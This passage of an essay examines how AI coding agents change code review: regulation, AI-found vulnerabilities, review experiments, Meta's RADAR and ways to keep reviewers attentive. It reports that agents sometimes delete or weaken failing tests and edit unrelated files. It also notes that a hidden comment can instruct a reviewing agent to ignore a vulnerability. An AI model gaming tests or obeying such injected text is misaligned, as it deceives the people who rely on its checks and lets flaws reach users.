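At OpenAI, Codex copied weak patterns already in the code, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote their preferences down as rules, and background agents now look for violations and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over years, and warns other teams not to expect the same results without similar investment. The product was a test version with hundreds of internal users, so mistakes were easy to correct.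 Lopopolo, whose company sells Codex, doesn't report how many defects reached those users.

### Rules that keep a person responsible

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach reverses how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't prepared for it. Other organisations have written rules to keep that responsibility with a person.

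OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, takes the opposite position to StrongDM. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* advises teams to give every AI-generated change a human owner and to have a developer approve it before merging, even if an AI tool has already approved it. The advice binds only organisations that adopt it. Guidance from Defra, the British government's environment department, also calls human review of AI-generated code essential, and requires a second reviewer for security-critical code.

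OWASP has practical reasons as well as legal ones. Agents sometimes make tests pass by deleting the ones that fail or weakening what they check, so an agent's tests are not independent evidence that its code works. Agents also edit files unrelated to the request, and reviewers focused on the request overlook those edits. OWASP considers this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work, but gives no figures.

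In August 2026, the developers of Debian, an operating system maintained by volunteers, voted on eight proposals, including a ban on AI-assisted contributions. They rejected the ban, with 257 preferring "none of the above" to it and 144 preferring the ban. Under the winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), contributors should understand, review and test AI-assisted work before submitting it. Newman and colleagues cite Debian as requiring human review of every pull request, but the resolution doesn't require a second person to review the work, so contributors can meet its standard by carefully checking their own AI-written changes.

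Unlike an AI reviewer, a named owner can explain a decision and face consequences for it, but naming someone doesn't help them notice a fault. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* describes an analysis of more than 300 code repositories by the firm OX Security, which found that AI-written code was no worse, line for line, than code written by people. The problem was the volume of AI-written code, and reading the code was among the first steps that teams dropped. If Debian's contributors are short of time, they may drop that step too, even though Debian's resolution relies on it.

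### Faults that AI found after people had missed them

AI has already found serious faults in code that experts had worked on for decades. In May 2026, the security firm Calif disclosed a 21-year-old flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The firm found it by pairing AI models with human experts (Ryan A., 2026, *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP*). The Hacker News (2026) lists a 23-year-old flaw in the core of the operating system OpenBSD among AI-assisted discoveries.

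Then, on 21 October, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two more flaws. Researchers from OpenAI and the security firms Calif and Wiz had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the flaws affected software behind about 70% of websites. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and The Hacker News explains that because they were in PHP itself, they exposed sites whose own code was secure. OpenAI said that Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to identify one of the two (EconoTimes, *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws*, 2026).

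These discoveries are strong evidence that AI can catch deep faults as well as trivial ones. However, an audit is quite different from reviewing each day's changes, because specialists choose what to examine, can spend a long time on it, and check what the AI reports. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a joint project with OpenAI that found hundreds of bugs in 19 open-source projects in its first week. It also warns that maintainers now have to separate real vulnerabilities from plausible false alarms. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that security engineers check the findings first to spare maintainers some of that work.

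A list of successes also leaves out the faults that AI missed, so we can't use it to estimate what share an AI reviewer would catch. Some of the listed faults would be wrong in any program. The 21-year-old PHP flaw and the OpenBSD flaw, for example, both let a program use a piece of memory after giving it up. A reviewer can recognise that mistake without knowing what the software is for, but has to know the tax rules to check whether a shop's software charges the right tax.

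### What happens when the code doesn't reveal the rule

In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), independent researcher Zietsman tested this difference in three small experiments. Each experiment used five short Python functions, each containing one planted bug. AI models reviewed every function five times without a separate statement of what the function should do.

In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a number off by one or a wrong rule for leap years. Claude found all of them every time.

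The second experiment used bugs that broke the conventions of a particular trade. The descriptions inside the functions originally gave away the correct rules, so Zietsman replaced them with neutral ones. Claude still found three of the five bugs every time, apparently because the code held clues, such as a year fixed at 365 days. It found a fourth in four of five attempts. It never found the last, which was in a function that estimated interest rates using a mathematically reasonable method that bond markets don't use. In all five reviews, Claude raised a different concern and declared the function correct.

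In the third experiment, Zietsman compared four AI tools on rules from five industries. The table shows how many times out of five each tool found the bug.

| Planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong boundary for the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| External cause of an injury accepted as the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
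| Wrong check on a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong electricity charge | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In all five reviews, Claude missed the swapped fuel reserves and stated the wrong figures as the official rule. Amazon Q found the gas-industry bug in only two of five reviews of the same code, which counts against Monperrus's description of agents' reviews as deterministic.

Tests based on the correct rules caught every bug in all three experiments, but the person who wrote them knew where the bugs were. The experiments were tiny, and newer models have replaced the ones Zietsman used. No people reviewed the functions for comparison, and a senior engineer who had never worked with hospital records would probably have missed the diagnosis rule too. The results are better evidence that a reviewer needs the rule than that the reviewer needs to be human. A better model may need to be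 given fewer published rules, but somebody still has to give it a company's private ones.

### Why a second AI reviewer may add little

In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026), one surveyed developer doubted that AI could both write and review code, because "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it." Statisticians would call this *correlated error*, where two checks tend to fail on the same cases. If the same model writes and reviews the code, or the two models were trained on similar material, whatever caused a mistake in the code may also cause the review to miss it.

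Suppose an AI reviewer misses 200 of 1,000 faults, and a team adds a second AI reviewer that also misses 20% of all faults. If the second reviewer's misses are unrelated to the first's, it will catch 160 of the remaining 200. If it tends to miss the same faults, it might catch only 40. Now suppose the team instead adds a person who misses half of all faults, but for unrelated reasons. She will catch 100 of the remaining 200, which is more than the AI that tends to miss the same faults as the first, even though she is much less accurate overall.

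This may be the best reason to keep people in review once AI is more accurate than they are. It applies only if the reviewer reads closely, knows things the AI doesn't, and forms an independent opinion. An experiment with older AI models suggests that the last condition is hard to meet. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025), Tufano and colleagues gave some reviewers AI-written comments to start from. Those reviewers concentrated on the places the comments pointed to. They found more minor problems than reviewers who worked without the comments, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. Today's models would probably write better comments, but people might then be even less inclined to look elsewhere. Among the Microsoft developers who told Newman and colleagues how they responded to AI comments, 57% said they used them to understand a change or guide their attention.

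Zietsman's experiments show that models from different companies can have the same gaps in knowledge, since all four tools missed the diagnosis rule. They don't show that a model overlooks its own mistakes, because Zietsman planted the bugs. Monperrus proposes to address correlated error by using several agents built on different models and requiring them all to approve. The experiments give this some support, since adding Gemini to the other three tools would have caught the swapped fuel reserves.

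However, requiring agents to agree can also hold up sound changes. If five agents each object to 5% of sound changes, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 23% of sound changes will draw at least one false objection. Agents can resolve many of these with little effort, but an author who follows bad advice may break working code. One engineer told Newman and colleagues that some AI comments made no sense but sounded plausible enough that people acted on them, which introduced new problems.

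Attackers can also manipulate AI reviewers with code comments that a person would just find very strange. Monperrus acknowledges that a hidden instruction in a comment could tell the reviewing agent to ignore a vulnerability, and that nobody has a complete defence.

A test can be a more independent check than another AI reviewer if someone other than the coding agent decides what it should verify. At the shop, an engineer could write a test that builds each new index on a full-size copy of the orders table while simulated customers place orders. The unsafe command would fail that test, and so would every similar command after it, even once the engineer had left. But someone first has to realise that a large table and a busy shop could be a problem. That takes the same foresight as reviewing, though the engineer needs it only once for each kind of fault.

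### AI review in everyday use

In Newman and colleagues' survey of developers, 82% had personally used AI for review. Asked about its effects, 78% said it had made their reviews better and 4% said worse, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% said slower.

Even so, none of the four measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. Newman and colleagues think the likely reason is that heavy workloads led people to try AI. If each review takes less time but the number of reviews keeps growing, a reviewer can still fall behind.

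The developers also saw problems with AI review. Just over half (54%) found at least half the time that AI comments had missed an important issue, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on AI. Developers reported useful ways to handle most of the other difficulties, such as giving the AI instructions specific to their codebase, but they had no strategy for overreliance. These are opinions, so they can't show whether AI-assisted reviewers miss fewer faults.

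Spreading knowledge may be the review goal that AI serves least well. Newman and colleagues found that 62% of respondents felt their exchanges with authors had become less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed. One engineer didn't want to automate review completely because review was the main way to find out what was happening in the product. An agent's explanation helps only people who think to ask for it. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose some informal conversation, and suggests replacing it with mentoring and pair programming.

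Coding agents often review their own code, but developers usually review it too. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so many organisations must use agents' reviews in addition to human ones. The manual reviews may not be very deep, since 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail.

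The survey also raises doubts about Monperrus's plan to save people's attention for high-risk changes, because 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, suggests sorting changes by the damage they could do, whoever wrote them. An engineer who owns the relevant area would review any change to payments, access rights or the structure of a database. That rule would have sent the shop's index build to someone who knew the orders table, even though the pull request seemed to be for a simple search page.

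Gill says that most of CodeRabbit's low-risk changes now ship without human review, and that the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review must get human review until their record improves. Few organisations could safely copy this at present. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks the defects that reach production, and without that record a team can't tell whether the changes it no longer reviews were low-risk.

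## What could keep experienced engineers able to check AI's work?

Meta already lets many low-risk changes skip human review. In one year, monthly code changes per developer at the company rose by 51%, while the share reviewed within a day fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response, a system called RADAR that can approve a change without a person reading it. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them.

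### Deciding which changes people read

RADAR puts each change through a series of filters. For changes that people wrote, fixed rules first exclude sensitive areas, such as code that falls under US financial-reporting law. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of people's changes qualify, but the safest half of changes from automated sources with a good record can. A language model also reads the code and must place every part in a harmless category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A person reviews any change that fails.

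Engineers reverted RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR's changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. The comparison favors RADAR, because it is designed to pick out harmless changes, which should fail less often whoever reviews them. A fairer test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers. Experts at Meta did examine each incident, and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught the problem.

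Reviewers learn a codebase partly by reading other people's changes, so they learn less when RADAR handles those changes instead. Adams and colleagues think the savings are worth this loss for now, since the changes that RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they warn that this may shift as it handles more.

### Dividing 40 review hours among 300 changes

Suppose a team makes 300 changes a week and has 40 hours to review them, which is what five people could offer at eight hours each. That allows eight minutes per change. At the 150 lines an hour that Fagan planned for, a reviewer would read 20 lines in eight minutes, and the median change at the company He and colleagues studied had 61. The team could instead divide its time by risk:

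| Use of time | Changes | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk: databases, security, payments, architecture | 30 | 45 | 22.5 |
| Medium risk | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Low risk, random sample | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Low risk, unread | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning review findings into automatic checks | – | – | 2.5 |

Two thirds of the changes get no human review. For those, the team relies on tests, AI reviewers, staged release and the ability to undo a bad change, and on having sorted the changes correctly.

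How much that matters depends on where the faults are. Suppose ten of the 300 changes contain a serious fault, and reviewers find 70% of faults when they read carefully but only 30% in ten minutes or less. Adams and colleagues give an example in which their risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause incidents. At that rate, six of the ten faults would be in the high-risk group. If the other four were split evenly between medium and low risk, the team would catch about five of the ten, compared with three if it spent eight minutes on every change.

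But if the sorting were no better than chance, the high-risk group would contain only one of the eight faults. The team would then catch about 1.5 of them, half as many as if it had skimmed everything, so a team that can't tell which changes are dangerous is better off not sorting them.

The random sample tests the sorting, but slowly. At ten changes a week, it covers 130 in a quarter. If 1% of low-risk changes were faulty, there would be a 27% chance that the quarter's sample contained no faulty changes. So the team also needs a record of which faults reached customers and which group each came from.

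Sorting changes accurately by risk might also help reviewers stay alert. In this example, one change in 30 has a serious fault, but one in five of the high-risk changes does. People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the same is true of code reviewers and faults, they should be more alert when reviewing only risky changes than when reviewing everything.

### Smaller changes, and authors who understand them

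At the online shop, the dangerous database instruction was in the same pull request as a search page. If it had been in its own pull request, the reviewer would have had nothing else to look at. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which reviewers were more likely to miss important changes when a pull request mixed unrelated tasks. But each extra pull request needs its own test run and approval, and a reviewer who sees ten fragments may not see how they fit together.

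For changes that stay large, *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a tool that marks the code that most needs human reading and puts correctness, security and performance ahead of style. Reviewers may then stop looking elsewhere, as they tended to when Tufano and colleagues gave them AI comments to start from.

Other proposals put more of the work on whoever submits the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 119 respondents (59.5%) said they asked for things like a human explanation, disclosure of AI use or a clear owner before they would review a change. According to *Vibe Coding*, the Linux kernel project requires a label on AI-assisted contributions and forbids agents from signing them off. A label alone may do little, since the one Butler and colleagues attached to code had no detectable effect on reviewers.

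The evidence is better for making people explain the code. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), one group of beginners had to explain AI-written code before they could use it. Their programs scored 89.1%, compared with 92.4% for people who used AI freely and 65.2% for people without it. When the two AI groups later had to maintain software alone, those who had explained the code failed about half as often as those who had used AI freely. The explanations took a median of 14 minutes, which seems worthwhile for a beginner, but a busy senior engineer might ask the agent to write the explanation.

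*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a check that would be harder to fake, for the companies that build the most advanced AI. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain how the work is designed, how it behaves and how it fails, without AI to answer for them. At least one of them must understand each important part. If nobody understands a part, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until somebody has learned it. Individuals face no penalty, so they have less reason to bluff.

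Auditors could examine a random sample of the work instead of all of it. If a share f of the work would fail an audit, n random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding a failure requires 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if only 5% would.

Nobody has tested the audit scheme, and it needs auditors about as expert as the people they question. Bodkin and colleagues also expect audits to make people check their work more carefully. They cite a study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, but it is weak support because making pilots accountable had no significant effect.

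Explaining code is also different from noticing what is wrong with it. The author at the shop could have explained what an index does. But an auditor who asked how the change might fail would have had a decent chance of considering the size of the table.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

Teams could, with little effort, rotate reviewers so that nobody reads the same agent's work for months on end, but people review unfamiliar code badly. Of the Microsoft developers asked by Newman and colleagues, 30% had instead narrowed the part of the codebase they review. A team could rotate the work among the two or three people who know a component, if it has that many.

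A team could also audit long runs of approvals. If an engineer had approved, say, 50 changes in a row without comment, a second engineer would reread a few of them. If the second engineer also found nothing, the first engineer's trust was probably justified. The audits would take review time, but they would help to separate habituation from justified trust, which approval records alone can't do. Nobody seems to have tested rotation or these audits in code review.

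A third suggestion is for reviewers to write down their own judgment before they see any AI comments. One sentence might be enough, such as "The main risk here is the index build." The reviewer can then compare that judgment with the AI's comments. This addresses overreliance, for which the developers at Microsoft had no strategy. *Agents That Teach* mentions similar designs in other fields, and programming lessons that make learners tackle a problem before they see the AI's code. It is unknown whether writing down a judgment first helps experienced reviewers find more faults. It would also delay the AI's help with understanding the change, which is the most common use among reviewers who described how they review with AI (79%).

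Airports have gone furthest in testing whether people are still paying attention. Many countries require a system called threat image projection, which inserts fake guns and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners find out immediately when a threat they detected was fake, and they have to retrain if their monthly scores fall too low. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) warns that unrealistic images could make the system less effective.

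Planted targets may also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had 32 students search screens of similar shapes for a T or an O. When the researchers mixed in extra screens with planted targets and told students afterwards where the target was, the students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets, up from 68.0%. In a related experiment, planting only one kind of target did not help people find the other kind. Becker and colleagues think planting works because people come to expect that target and look for things that resemble it. They also list remedies that failed in earlier studies, including making people wait before they answer, which suggests that requiring a minimum review time may not help either.

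A code review tool could submit pull requests with known faults and block them from merging even if the reviewer approves them. If a reviewer misses a fault, the tool could disclose that the change contains a serious one and ask for a second look. The second look would help distinguish a lapse of attention from a lack of skill.

There seems to be no published trial of planting faults in code for reviewers to find. If a team catches 18 of 30 planted faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. That is enough to learn something about a team over several months, but little about any individual. In the experiment where detection rose to 75.6%, a quarter of the screens were planted. To match that, a team with 300 real changes would need 100 fake ones, so a handful of planted faults could measure attention without improving it much.

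### Practice without AI

*AI as Teammate* (2026), an article about medical training, argues that lost skill is in principle the most straightforward of AI's harms to repair, because people can go back to the practice that AI displaced. For engineers, the simplest way to do this is a regular day without AI. The website No AI Fridays asks teams to turn off their AI assistants once a week, write code by hand and read the documentation. It allows AI reviewers to comment on the handwritten code, on the grounds that a person can learn from the feedback. So far it names one company, HTMX, whose chief executive has made the day compulsory, and it reports no results.

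If AI doubles an engineer's output, working without it one day in five reduces the week's output by 10%. That loss may be acceptable, but the benefit is unclear. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating between work with and without AI, and says the practice has to get harder over time and include feedback, but it did not test such a programme. The Polish doctors already alternated, and they still found fewer growths on their days without AI, though AI may not have been the cause.

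A day without AI, like the rule that makes pilots practise landings, mainly preserves the skill being practised. An engineer who spends every Friday writing search pages will stay good at writing them, and some of that skill may carry over to review. Five participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment said that their own mistakes while writing a program had shown them where to look for faults in it. But that was in the same session and about the same program, so it doesn't show whether practice helps engineers review other code later.

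Drills on past incidents would be closer to a pilot's simulator check. The team restores a copy of the system as it was just before an old failure, and an engineer who wasn't involved has to find the cause without AI. At the shop, she would see only that orders had stopped, and would have to trace the problem back to the index build. Preparing each drill could easily take a day.

Airline training may have helped the pilots in Casner's simulator so little because it repeated a few familiar failures. A software team would therefore need to practice on varied incidents, perhaps borrowed from other teams. Unlike a pilot, an engineer who does badly in this practice can keep approving changes unless her employer stops her.

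The remaining proposal is to discuss the design before a person or an AI agent writes the code. One engineering manager told Newman and colleagues that he asks his team to write a plan explaining the design and the reasons for it, and to keep the plan with the code change. Unlike recurrent training, this is part of the ordinary job. It is more like having pilots navigate for themselves, which kept their minds on the flight better than watching a computer do it. The evidence for discussing designs first comes from interviews, and the Microsoft survey suggests that the practice is in decline.

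Software might also help people keep track of a system that agents are changing. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave eight developers a live map of a project's parts while an agent worked on it, and gave eight others only a chat window. Both groups scored about the same on the main test of understanding. The developers with the map better understood how the parts were related and trusted the agent less, but found the work more mentally demanding. With only 16 participants, the study is weak evidence. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) showed people a short summary of what they had asked an AI assistant to do and which steps they had worked through themselves. People who saw these summaries left less of the thinking to the assistant.

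### What developers say has helped

Newman and colleagues asked developers at Microsoft which code review strategies they had used or seen used, and which two had helped most. The table shows 10 of the 14 strategies.

| Strategy | Used or seen | In top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the change's purpose and their decisions | 36% | 26% |
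| Someone writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready (for example, building successfully) before review | 41% | 15% |
| A standard process sends changes to the right reviewer | 26% | 12% |
| A limit blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| The team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
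| Authors say how they used AI and how well they understand the change | 18% | 10% |
| Reviewers get training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

These are opinions about what helped, and Newman and colleagues stress that they don't demonstrate effectiveness. The ranking also favours common practices. Only 12% had come across training or knowledge-sharing sessions, but 10% put them in their top two, so nearly everyone who had tried them seems to have valued them. (Someone who had seen only two strategies may have picked both by default.)

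Most of the popular strategies make the reviewer's job easier, which should help reviewers pay attention but doesn't give them practice at finding faults. Training is the only strategy in the table aimed at the reviewer's ability.

*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* combines several of these ideas into "layered supervision." Written specifications and instructions guide the agent before it starts. Automated checks then block code that breaks a rule. People concentrate on questions that neither layer can settle, such as whether a design will suit the system in five years. One engineer's policy was to turn every rule worth having into an automated check. At the shop, a short script could reject every index command that blocks writes.

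The scheme is sensible, and most of its parts are older than AI. But the scheme as a whole only describes what five practitioners do, one of whom is a co-author, and nobody has compared it with ordinary review. It also takes a lot of time at the start. One of the five estimated that he now spends two thirds of his time refining specifications. The scheme also depends on people who know which rules to write. Teams that adopt AI widely without enough senior engineers may build up risks that they can't see.

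### Would this overload the senior engineers?

Many of these remedies need more time from the most experienced people. Suppose two of the five reviewers on the team with 40 review hours are senior. If they had to approve every change, as Amazon's reported rule required for some engineers' AI-assisted work, they would have 16 hours for 300 changes, or about three minutes each. At that pace, they would approve nearly everything while understanding very little of it. Any extra review hours would probably come out of the time they spend on the writing, debugging and design that keep their judgment sharp.

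The objection applies to blanket rules but is weaker against narrow ones. *Vibe Coding* describes a 90-day programme at Amazon that required two-person review only for changes to about 335 critical systems. Even so, the 30 high-risk changes in the example need 22.5 hours, more than the two seniors have. A less experienced engineer could read each change first and write down what might go wrong, and a senior could then check both the reasoning and the code. That might save some senior time and would give future seniors practice they may no longer get from routine coding.

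The team could also accept only as many risky changes as its senior engineers have time to read carefully. At 45 minutes per change, two seniors with a combined 16 hours a week can read 21, so nine of the week's 30 risky changes would have to wait. The company would lose some of the speed it adopted agents to get. But if it merges all 30, nine changes it has classed as risky will go to customers each week without a senior engineer's careful reading.
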